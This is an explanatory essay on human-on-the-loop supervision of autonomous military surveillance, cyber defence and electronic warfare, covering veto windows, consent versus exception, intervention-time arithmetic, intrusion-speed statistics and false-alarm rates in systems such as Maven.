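# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous surveillance, cyber defence and electronic warfare

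## What does it mean for a human to be on the loop?

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts without waiting for approval while a person, the supervisor, monitors it and has the ability and authority to stop, override or redirect it. Armed forces have looked to this arrangement for wide-area surveillance, cyber defence and electronic warfare because much of that work moves too fast, or goes on too long, for a person to approve every step.

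The term "on the loop" makes sense only in contrast to "in the loop" and "out of the loop". When a human is in the loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts with nobody monitoring it or able to intervene while it runs.

Suppose a military network runs software that looks for computers an intruder may have taken over and disconnects them. A computer in a supply office begins sending files to an unfamiliar address. With a human in the loop, the software prompts an analyst to approve the disconnection and leaves the computer connected until she does. With a human on the loop, the software disconnects the computer at once and shows the analyst what it has done; she can reconnect the computer, allow it a few connections, or turn off automatic disconnection. With the human out of the loop, the software also disconnects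 the computer at once, but no analyst is watching, or she has no way to intervene. Somebody may review the log in the morning, but that is too late to count as supervision.

All three cases can use the same detection rule and the same switch, but they differ in what happens when the analyst does nothing. If the software needs her approval and she is away from her desk, a real intruder goes on copying files. If the software acts by itself while she is away, a false alarm leaves the supply office without its computer until she comes back.

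### Where the phrase comes from

The loop is a decision cycle, which American officers describe as observe, orient, decide and act, or OODA. An early official use of "on the loop" appears in the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a plan for developing the service's drones. One of its ten assumptions uses "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control, an engineering term. A later passage forecasts that by 2047 technology will cut the OODA cycle to micro- or nanoseconds, and that people will increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Both passages put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that it was already in use.

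The US Air Force's plan required commanders to set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their personnel. It also required that the people monitoring the system be able to override it or change its level of autonomy instantly. This second condition is hard to reconcile with the plan's forecast of cycles that last a microsecond, because a person cannot intervene within such a cycle and can only stop later ones. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the plan, so the plan is better evidence of vocabulary than of current policy.

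*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted the Air Force's forecast and used the phrase in arguing for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons by how much a person takes part. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. American policy calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

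Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if it was out of the loop, or if it had a person on the loop whose supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. The organisation wanted a ban, which gave it a reason to define the class broadly, and its definition does not specify how limited supervision must be for a weapon to count. Whatever its motive, it is right that a person can sit in front of a screen and have no influence on what the weapon does.

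Both documents are about drones and weapons. The definition has to be wider for surveillance or network defence, because the machine may act without using force, for example by turning a camera or disconnecting a computer.

### Consent, exception and the veto window

The engineering behind the phrase goes back to remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how an operator and a computer could divide the work of searching under water and recovering objects. The report became known for its scale of ten levels of automation, from human control to computer autonomy, which laid out the steps between at a time when many people thought of a system as either automated or not. The middle levels matter most for supervision. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.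 At level six, the person has time to stop the action before the computer goes ahead. At level seven, the computer acts and then tells the person what it did. Level seven guarantees only that the person is told, and a person on the loop also needs some way to act on that information.

The two sides of this divide have names in aviation research. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* applies to drones a list of seven modes from Billings, a specialist in cockpit automation. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals the operator sets but does not act until the operator agrees. Under management by exception, it performs every required action unless the operator steps in or reprograms it.

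Olson and Wuennenberg give the example of a drone on a collision course. Under management by consent, the drone asks permission before it turns away, so its designers have to give the operator enough information and time to make an informed decision, which research had found difficult under time pressure. Under management by exception, the drone turns without asking, and the operator can intervene afterwards if the manoeuvre was wrong. Olson and Wuennenberg thought this might demand more of the operator, even though it removes the approval step, because the operator now has to recognise what the aircraft is doing and why, and needs a means of intervening.

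*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies in which one person controls several drones. It uses "management by exception" to mean that the automation chooses an action and gives the operator a period in which to reject it before it acts. Olson and Wuennenberg use the same term for supervision in which the operator intervenes after the manoeuvre has begun.

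A veto window is a fixed delay in which a person can cancel an action before the machine carries it out. In the supply office, the software might announce that it will isolate the computer in sixty seconds. It waits for that minute, as it would under consent. If the analyst does not cancel, the isolation goes ahead, as it would under exception. The delay leaves the office exposed to a possible intruder for a minute longer, but it gives the analyst a chance to prevent a mistake instead of repairing it.

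The usefulness of a human veto depends on how long the operator has to use it. C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Human Rights Watch quoted an Army publication in which an operator certifies the target, which sounds like consent. It also quoted Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who described the operator's part as a veto with half a second in which to use it. The first account puts the operator in the loop and the second puts them on the loop, but if the operator has only half a second, the difference may hardly matter.

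Experiments with drone operators have favoured management by consent in some tasks and management by exception in others. Cummings and colleagues argued that the choice should depend heavily on the setting. They accepted management by exception for shutting down a reactor close to a critical state, but called it potentially dangerous in military command and control, where uncertainty is high and the situation depends on people's intentions. They were worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. Their distinction seems right, because engineers can list in advance the readings that call for a shutdown, and a needless shutdown mostly just loses electricity, whereas nobody can write a comparable list for an opponent who is trying to mislead the sensors.

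A single scale also misleadingly makes every step towards automation look like a step away from human control. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can have a high level of both. For example, the isolation software could act instantly and still give the analyst a clear account of each action, a quick way to reconnect a computer, and firm limits on which computers it may isolate. A version that waited for her approval but sent her hundreds of requests an hour would be less automatic and would leave her with less control.

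### A setting, not a kind of machine

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe how people use a system, and the same system can often be used either way. South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry robots along the Demilitarized Zone for testing in 2010. According to Human Rights Watch, the robot could detect people by itself but could not fire without a human command, while an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision to fire. Whether a soldier would be on the loop or out of it in that mode depends on whether anyone is watching and able to stop the gun, which can't be determined by inspecting the hardware.

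A human can also be on the loop for one function of a system and in the loop for another. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, spoke of moving the pilot from controlling one aircraft to being "on the loop" over a fleet of small drones that largely operate autonomously. A person would still decide on airstrikes. Calling the whole fleet "on the loop" would obscure that the human is in the loop for strikes, the more important function. Similarly, an administrator might let isolation software disconnect office laptops by itself but require approval before it disconnects the servers that run an airfield.

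### The three kinds of system

Wide-area surveillance is the continuous monitoring of a large region, such as a border or a stretch of sea, using cameras, radars and radio receivers, with software that detects, tracks and flags objects or activity. Much of what the software does by itself is choosing which vehicles to follow, where to point a camera and when to raise an alert. These choices seldom injure anyone directly, but they can cause harm when people rely on them. A mistaken alert can send a patrol or a missile towards a fishing boat, and a missed threat can endanger the people the surveillance was meant to protect.

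Automated cyber defence monitors logins, running programs and network traffic. It typically responds with containment, cutting off a suspect machine, account or connection, as in the supply office. An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that goes further by choosing and carrying out defensive actions on a network by itself. Mistakes mostly harm the defender's own side, because a false alarm can cut off a friendly unit's computer and a missed intruder can damage the same organisation.

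Electronic warfare includes electronic support, which detects, locates and identifies radio and radar emissions, and electronic attack, which uses emitted energy, chiefly for jamming or deception, against an opponent's radars, radios or navigation. If the software misidentifies a missile battery's radar, an aircrew may fly on unprotected. If it jams the wrong signal, it can silence friendly radios or disrupt civilian use of nearby frequencies. Satellite navigation is also at risk. The US Air Force warned in 2009 that the weak GPS signal is open to jamming and that its own drones depended on GPS. A supervisor who switches off a jammer cannot undo the effects of what it has already transmitted.

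### Time, information, authority and means

A supervisor needs four things to change an outcome: time, information, authority and means. Olson and Wuennenberg mention time and information when they discuss consent, and a means of intervening when they discuss exception. They treat authority as a property of the machine: its ability to give control inputs that the operator cannot override. A designer who gives the machine more of this authority leaves the supervisor with less.

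A supervisor needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and make the stop take effect. How much time is enough depends on how soon the harm becomes permanent. If the analyst reconnects the supply office after ten minutes, she has probably repaired most of the damage, but ten minutes may be far too long if the computer was directing fuel to aircraft about to take off.

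Time to veto a system's action is of little use if the operator lacks good information. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had about fifteen seconds to veto the computer's solution, but Cummings and colleagues report that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that the crews lacked training on a very complex system. With the same displays, more time might not have prevented the shootdowns.

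A supervisor can understand a problem and still lack the authority to fix it. The night analyst may see that the isolation was a mistake and have the reconnect button in front of her, but her orders reserve that decision for an officer who is asleep. Anyone who inspected only the software would miss this.

A supervisor needs the means to put a decision into effect, which are the controls and the communications link. Olson and Wuennenberg cite Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that gave its operators only limited manual control. An operator who sees another aircraft coming but cannot change the drone's rate of climb can only watch. A distant supervisor also depends on the link. The US Air Force made robust communications a precondition of supervisory control, but conceded in the same plan that no link is certain to get a message through. This is a routine concern in electronic warfare,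 where both sides may be jamming.

Supervision is thin when a person is present but lacks the time, information, authority or means to change the outcome. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. Supervision can also be thin when a human is in the loop. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, recommends a response to its operator and needs a command to fire, so the human is in the loop. But according to Human Rights Watch, the operator has to decide almost instantly for the interception to work.

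Some human judgement enters such a system through its programming. Of the five roles Sheridan gives a supervisor, planning and teaching come first, followed by monitoring, intervening and learning. Standing limits, which people set before activation to restrict what the machine may do, where, when and to what, can prevent more harm than any veto. But people write these limits for situations they foresee, and a supervisor is needed for the others. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. When supervision is minimal, supervisors remain responsible for the system but lose the ability to fulfil that responsibility.

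Outsiders often cannot tell which of the four things a supervisor of a fielded military system has. The German Mantis gun system, which protects bases against incoming projectiles, can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. According to a published description, the operator "only has to monitor" the engagement. Human Rights Watch could not establish from its sources whether monitoring included the power to override.

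## Why let the machine act before a person approves?

Militaries let machines act without prior approval for two separate reasons. Sometimes the machine has to respond before a person could answer a prompt. At other times there is no great hurry, but the sensors collect more than any staff could look through, and requiring approval would limit the force to as many actions as its staff can review.

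### The claim about machine speed

In a 2016 interview for Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech*, Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that forces would have to rely on machines in missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber "because you're going to fight those fights at machine speeds". The article's examples differ greatly in how much harm a mistake could do. At the low end, a radio might switch to a frequency that nobody is jamming, or software might erase malware from a computer. At the high end, Work pointed out that the US Navy's Aegis combat system already had an automatic setting for heavy raids, in which the machine chooses which threats to shoot at, with which weapons, and how many missiles to fire.

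Work wanted people to first set standing limits, which he called "the parameters of your initial response". He compared the arrangement to a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision, and accepted that the driver is out of the loop for those few seconds. In most other areas, he expected people to keep making the decisions with a computer's help. He gave no reaction times for any of the three areas.

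The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed six conditions that make autonomy more valuable: decisions must be quick, data are plentiful or varied, communications are unreliable, the action is complex, the mission is dangerous, or the mission is long. It gave cyber operations and missile defence as examples of work that needs quick decisions, and imagery and intelligence analysis as examples of work with plentiful data. The Board thought there might be no alternative to autonomy where a mission needs both speed and endurance, as missile, space and cyber defence do, because an attack may come in the middle of the night after months of quiet and leave seconds to respond.

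The Board noted that many air and missile defence systems already offered both a manual mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop.

Two years later, the Software Engineering Institute's *Man-on-the-Loop Architecture Research and Prototyping* (2018) cited the Board for the claim that the scale and speed of cyber-attacks would overwhelm human-in-the-loop defences. The institute, a federally funded research centre, was building a prototype to help the Pentagon move its analysis of surveillance data from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. The Pentagon office that sponsored the work wanted enough confidence in the system that personnel "do not feel impelled to jump back into the loop". Personnel may stay out of the loop because the software is accurate, but they may also do so because they have stopped checking it.

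The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* noted that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures of autonomous technology in any depth. That is a serious gap in a study that recommended faster adoption, because speed also makes a failure harder to stop.

The public case for letting electronic warfare systems act before a person approves rests more on physics and officials' statements than on published measurements. A radar pulse takes one millisecond to reach an aircraft 150 kilometres away and return, so a jammer built to fake the echo of that pulse can't wait for a person to approve it. Armed forces seldom publish how quickly particular radars change their signals or jammers respond, because an opponent could use the figures. The Board reported that American forces still managed their use of the radio spectrum by hand and planned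 most of it in advance. It judged that this could neither make the best use of the spectrum nor deny it to an enemy, and proposed software to coordinate sensors, radios and jammers.

### How fast do intruders move?

Cyber defence has many more published figures. Most of the recent ones come from security vendors, which sell protection against the attacks they describe and count only the intrusions they detect.

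CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives 29 minutes as the average "breakout time" of criminal intruders in 2025, measured from their first access to their first move deeper into the network. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the thieves began copying data within four minutes. An analyst who needs a minute or two to judge an alert could approve an isolation well within 29 minutes if the alert comes promptly and she is free to look at it, but she could not do so within 27 seconds. The average therefore supports staffing the night shift, and only the fastest intrusions make it necessary for the machine to act before an analyst approves.

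*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarised the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and handing its access to another, which may then deploy ransomware. The median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group gets access almost at once. It can use that access whenever it likes, so the damage does not necessarily come within 22 seconds.

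Mandiant also reports much longer delays. Intruders had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For cyber espionage, probably the greater worry for a military network, the median was 122 days. Removing the approval step would cut a minute or so from those four months, because the delay is in detecting the spy.

Attackers also race to use newly published software flaws. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) looked at flaws for which somebody had released working demonstration code, and found that 88% of the exploitation observed from January to June 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike now counts automated attacks as well as intrusions by a person at a keyboard, so comparisons with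 earlier editions are unreliable.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a mixed trend in data from VulnCheck, another vendor. Of 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23.43% on or before the day the flaw appeared in the public CVE catalogue, down from 28.93% in 2025. But over the same period, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Kutscher's estimate was a mean of minus seven days, which implies exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists.

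All three measures can be right. CrowdStrike counts attacks, which cluster just after somebody releases the code. Garrity counts flaws, including old ones that attackers start using months later. Kutscher gives a mean, and a few flaws exploited long before they were patched can pull it below zero.

This does little to show that software must install patches without approval. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, which leaves time for a person to approve the patch. If attackers strike before a patch exists, faster approval doesn't help, and the defender has to rely on detecting the intruder and containing the damage.

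### More pictures than anyone can watch

The main argument for automating wide-area surveillance is the volume of data. Gorgon Stare and ARGUS are airborne camera systems that film a large area at once. The Defense Science Board found that the resolution and coverage of such sensors had increased so much that radio links could not send all their imagery to the ground at full resolution, even when nobody was interfering with the links. Analysts still reviewed video by hand, although little of it contained anything relevant.

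A hypothetical camera that takes a one-billion-pixel picture twice a second and stores each pixel in one byte would produce two gigabytes a second, or 7.2 terabytes an hour. A link that carries 100 megabits a second would need 160 hours to send one hour of recording. Compressing the pictures twentyfold would cut this to eight hours, still far too slow for live use. Even with a perfect link, showing a single picture in full detail would take about 480 high-definition screens.

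Something on the aircraft therefore has to choose which parts of the picture to send. The Board recommended a trial of software for this, aiming for a better than 90% likelihood that the transmitted stream would include the target information. A system that only just met this goal could leave out almost one target in ten, and an analyst on the ground couldn't object because she wouldn't know what had been left out. The Board also wanted the full data kept for calibrating and retraining the software, which would at least let someone discover the omissions afterwards.

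Network defence has both problems. Tutelage, a system that protects the Pentagon's unclassified network, was inspecting more than three million packets (small units of network traffic) every second when the Board wrote. People could not have approved those decisions one by one, even if attacks moved slowly.

### What a late stop costs

Once the machine acts first, the supervisor's intervention comes after some of the actions. If the machine acts at a steady rate, a simple formula gives their number:

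**actions taken before a stop = action rate × time to intervene**

Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, 40 seconds to understand it and 15 seconds to decide what to do, and that stopping the system takes another 5 seconds. Her time to intervene is 80 seconds. In that time, faulty software that isolates two computers a second will cut off 160 of them, and a jammer that changes its signal every 10 milliseconds will make 8,000 changes.

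A better display might cut the supervisor's time to understand the problem from 40 seconds to 10, which would reduce the 160 isolations to 100. Limiting the software to one isolation every ten seconds would reduce the 160 to eight. The designer could also make the software stop after 20 isolations and ask for permission to continue, which would keep the number from exceeding 20 even if the supervisor never responded. But under either limit, malicious software would outrun the defence if it spread faster than the permitted isolations could contain it.

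The formula counts actions rather than harm. Cutting off the one server that directs fuel to an airfield could do more harm than cutting off 160 laptops, and 8,000 changes to a jamming signal may do no more harm than a single change if they all stay within the same harmless band.

The same multiplication shows why approval becomes impractical at high rates. If an analyst needs 55 seconds to understand and decide on a proposed isolation, and the software proposes two every second, 110 analysts would have to be working at all times to keep up.

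### What can a person still stop?

Whether a supervisor can prevent harm depends on how long she takes to intervene (*T*), how long after the start of a single action its harm becomes permanent (*d*), and how long the whole run of actions lasts (*L*).

If *T* is shorter than *d*, she can stop or reverse each action, provided the actions come slowly enough for her to consider them one at a time. If *T* is longer than *d* but shorter than *L*, she is too late for the actions already taken but can stop the rest of the run. If *T* is at least as long as *L*, the run is over by the time her stop takes effect, and people can control the outcome only through limits they set beforehand.

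The table places some typical functions, assuming that *T* is about 80 seconds.

| What a person can do | Wide-area surveillance | Cyber defence | Electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or reverse each action | An alert that sends a patrol on a twenty-minute drive | Isolation of one office laptop | Jamming that the system announces several minutes ahead |
| Stop only a run of actions | A camera that keeps following the wrong vehicles | A burst of mistaken isolations, or a faulty traffic filter | Rapid signal changes during several minutes of jamming |
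| Only set limits beforehand | Discarding imagery on board before anyone sees it | Erasing a file without keeping a copy | Deceiving a missile in its last seconds of flight |

A function can move between the rows without any change in its algorithm. If the only analyst is at lunch, *T* is an hour, and even the patrol will have arrived before she can recall it. A veto window has the opposite effect because it delays the start of the harm. Keeping a copy of each file makes erasure reversible but uses some disk space. The Patriot crews in Iraq had only fifteen seconds, so a supervisor who needed eighty would have been in the bottom row, regardless of her official title.

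Work's example of a car that brakes automatically also belongs in the bottom row. The driver plays no part in the stop, though she can switch the feature off before her next journey. Similarly, an officer who cannot veto one automatic response may still be able to change the system's limits before the next attack. That is useful, but it doesn't help anyone harmed by the first response.

### How far does the argument go?

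Supporters of automation sometimes use the volume of data to justify more than it can. If a camera produces too much footage to watch, software has to select what people see. That doesn't justify letting software send the patrol, since few of the selected events will need one and a person may have several minutes to consider each. The need for speed is a similarly limited justification. If an intruder moves through a network in 27 seconds, there is good reason to isolate a computer at once, but not to wipe it at once, because the isolated computer can wait for an analyst.

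The Defense Science Board proposed automated cyber response software that would develop ways to block an attack and carry out only those that fell within the law, policy and the defender's authority. If every option broke a rule, the software would flag the conflict and look for a workaround or request a waiver. The Board accepted that the workaround or waiver might come too late to stop the attack in progress.

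Much useful cyber defence work is also slow. The Board wrote that many victims had failed to fix published flaws or had poorly trained staff who made elementary mistakes. A decade later, Kutscher still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Faster automatic responses might limit the damage, but they wouldn't correct these failures.

An unsigned opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) makes the strongest recent case for automating these sources of delay, based on competition. It argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, and that an adversary who removes that person will be faster by orders of magnitude. As evidence, it cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the mean time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack on it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month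 in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028.

Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* points out that the clock tracks only publicly disclosed flaws that are known to have been exploited. This leaves out secret attacks, which may be faster, and the many flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. Garrity's data for the first half of 2026 show only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every hundred newly published ones. The clock is good evidence that attackers move quickly on the flaws they choose, but not that a typical flaw needs a response within a day.

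"The adversary will not wait" shows that waiting has a cost. It doesn't show that the automatic action will be correct. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *W* the harm from waiting for approval if it is, and *F* the harm from a needless isolation. If the analyst would catch every false alarm, acting first does less harm on average when

***p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *F***

Suppose an office loses one hour of work when the software isolates a computer needlessly, and nine when it waits during a real attack. The software should act first if more than one alert in ten is genuine. If the computer runs an airfield and isolating it needlessly loses 81 hours, more than nine alerts in ten would have to be genuine. A faster adversary increases the hours lost by waiting, but the share of alerts that are genuine depends on the detector, and someone has to measure it.

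An adversary can also lower *p* on purpose. The Board warned that military systems, unlike most commercial ones, face opponents who try to deceive them. If a defender's software isolates any computer that shows certain signs of intrusion, an attacker who can fake those signs can make the software quickly disconnect the defender's own network.

The inequality above assumes that the analyst catches the false alarms, and people who favour automation can fairly object that she may not. According to the Cipher Brief piece, a reviewer who cannot check the machine's work at the pace of the operation ends up approving whatever it proposes, which adds delay without adding safety. If the analyst catches only a fraction *c* of the false alarms, the right-hand side shrinks to *c* × (1 − *p*) × *F*. When *c* is zero, waiting for her has no benefit. The remedy might be to let the machine act, but it might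 equally be to give her fewer cases and better information, and the piece allows for both.

Another reply is that defenders have to prepare for the fastest attack rather than the average one, because the attacker chooses when and how to attack. This is persuasive for actions that are easy to reverse. Card companies already work this way. The Board noted that the American industry monitors more than 1,200 transactions a second and identifies fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. A customer whose card the software wrongly refuses can phone the bank. This reasoning is harder to apply to an action that nobody can undo, because a defender who prepares for the worst attack in this way must also accept the machine's worst mistakes.

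Supporters add that AI will soon make attacks even faster. CrowdStrike expects the time to exploitation to keep shrinking as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. Garrity's early data give this limited support. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI assistance, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. But he cautioned that exploitation often comes to light months or years after disclosure, so these numbers may rise.

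The Cipher Brief piece argues that policy should separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and it does not recommend full autonomy everywhere. It treats patching a flaw in an isolated system as a different decision from choosing a target for a lethal strike. It also acknowledges that trust has to come from testing, including tests against a simulated adversary and under realistic conditions, and that this evidence does not yet exist for most of the autonomous capabilities forces are fielding or considering.

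## What does the supervisor of wide-area surveillance do?

The supervisor of a wide-area surveillance system mostly watches the small part of the area that software has picked out. She decides whether to accept what the software found, change how it searches, or look again with another sensor. The software takes several steps without approval before anything reaches her screen, and she may be unable to spot errors in them.

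### From the sensor to the report

Suppose an army is looking for fifty rocket-launcher trucks in the ordinary traffic of a province. It might start with an airborne wide-area camera like Gorgon Stare, which the US Air Force flew on drones over Afghanistan in the 2010s. With the recording, analysts can trace a car back from a bombing to the house it came from. Finding the trucks while they are still moving is harder, because the search has to keep up with the images as they arrive.

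Detection software first scores each part of a picture by how closely it resembles examples that people have labelled, and flags anything above a threshold. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting, a yellow box then appears around the object on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

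Tracking software joins these detections into a path. If the camera takes two pictures a second, a truck travelling at 20 metres a second moves 10 metres between them. The software predicts where the truck should be next and adds the detection closest to that position to the truck's path. But if two trucks drive under a bridge and only one comes out, the software may join it to the other truck's path, even though every detection was correct.

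The software then matches tracks with data from other sensors. A radio receiver might place a military transmitter somewhere inside a circle 500 metres wide that also contains a dozen civilian vehicles. As the traffic moves, the software can work out which vehicle stays with the signal. A bad match makes a bread van look like a military vehicle confirmed by two sensors. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

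Next, the system may re-aim another sensor, such as a narrow-view camera, for a closer look. There is little public evidence that American satellites do this automatically. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, described exercises in which new software cut the time to create a satellite collection request from 60 minutes to five. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and government. In his example, a person makes requests faster, so the human is still in the loop.

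The last two steps are the alert, which draws an analyst's attention to something, and the report, which goes to people outside the surveillance team who may act on it. An analyst usually reviews the alert before it becomes a report, but at the NGA this no longer always happens.

### Maven and machine-generated intelligence

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* recounts that the team sent its first software to the Middle East that December, and that within a week the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. The project later split into NGA Maven, which analyses images and video, and the Maven Smart System, which combines those detections with other intelligence and helps plan strikes.

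In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the same memo moved oversight from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. CSIS describes this as a transfer of the Maven Smart System specifically. The NGA had been producing the computer-vision models, so a supervisor who keeps seeing the same false alarm may have to ask a different organisation to fix the detector.

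Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. At two minutes each, reviewing four million would take nearly 17,000 people a full eight-hour shift, and that is roughly the NGA's entire workforce. People clearly cannot review every detection individually, even though many must take far less than two minutes and one parked tank can produce a new detection in every picture.

Markham (2026), the NGA's deputy director, told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users by March 2026, up from the 20,000 that Whitworth reported ten months earlier. Military commands told the agency that Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Markham also estimated that automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work at the agency's regional data centres. Neither Markham nor Whitworth gave an error rate.

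The most specific public error rates come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites these data, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These results and those from Maven's first week in the field probably reflect different objects and conditions, so they don't show that Maven got worse. The software may also have improved since 2024. CSIS writes that it has improved dramatically, but gives no newer error rate.

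Officials describe human review in general terms. CSIS reports that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels that AI produces, and that Maven lets them do this quickly. Whitworth mentioned an Army goal for a unit to make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, which suggests how quick the review may have to be. If twenty people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

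Some intelligence products are now sent out without this review. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that software at the NGA was making and distributing products by itself, including to senior levels of government. Each product is labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label also shows whether software analysed the image, distributed the product, or both, and software fills in these details too. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

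The label is useful, but it moves some of the checking to the reader, who has less time and usually less skill with imagery than an analyst. These products have a person on the loop only if someone monitors them as they go out and can recall a bad one. Whitworth did not describe anyone with that job, but he did say that a model used for targeting, warning or the safety of navigation may need a human to double-check it.

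The NGA also checks some models before anyone uses them. By May 2025, it had accredited two under a scheme that tests models against its standards, and it had invited other organisations to apply. At the same time, Whitworth praised a system that lets soldiers train a new detection model in the field in hours or days. A supervisor therefore needs to know which model drew the box, because it may be an accredited model or one that soldiers trained the day before.

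### Fifty trucks among fifty thousand vehicles

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 50,000 vehicles pass through the province each day and 50 of them are the launchers. The software detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

- Correct alerts: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
- False alarms: 49,950 × 0.01 = 499.5
- All alerts: 547
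- Share of alerts that are correct: 47.5 ÷ 547, or about 9%

An analyst who spent two minutes on each alert would need 18 hours to review a day's alerts, including more than 16 hours on vehicles that are not launchers. The software would still save a lot of work, because checking all 50,000 vehicles at that rate would take 1,667 hours.

For the same reason, a supervisor can learn little from a single accuracy figure. The software in the example classifies 99% of vehicles correctly, but software that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them and would miss every launcher. To judge Maven's 60%, a supervisor would need to know how many real targets it missed and how many false ones it reported in places where targets are as rare as in her area.

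Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it also removes real launchers that score low, perhaps because trees half cover them. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented but plausible rates. The second row is the example above.

| Threshold | Launchers detected | Other vehicles flagged | Alerts a day | Alerts that are correct | Review time | Launchers missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
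| Low | 99% | 5% | 2,547 | 2% | 85 hours | 0.5 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 547 | 9% | 18 hours | 2.5 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 90 | 44% | 3 hours | 10 |
| Very high | 60% | 0.01% | 35 | 86% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 20 |

An analyst working alone would find the very high threshold much more pleasant because her queue would be short and nearly every alert would be real, but the software would miss 20 launchers a day. With three analysts on the medium threshold, the army would miss two or three a day. The choice of threshold depends on how many reviewers there are and how much harm a missed launcher does, and the detector's designers don't know either of these things.

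### What the supervisor can change

Rejecting a detection is the quickest thing a supervisor can do, taking her two minutes, but it removes only one false alarm. If the same water tanker drives past every morning, she will have to reject it each time until someone retrains the software. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the NGA's associate director for operations, described such a process in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, in which the agency feeds analysts' observations back into its AI systems to improve later analysis. A wrong rejection can be serious, because a colleague may catch a false alarm that she let through but is unlikely to look for a launcher that she dismissed.

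Changing the threshold affects every later alert, with the drawbacks shown in the table. The supervisor can limit these by lowering it only where a miss would matter most, for example within rocket range of an airfield. In published descriptions of Maven, users validate labels, but it is unclear whether an ordinary user can change the threshold. If only an engineer can, the supervisor has to work with the queue she gets.

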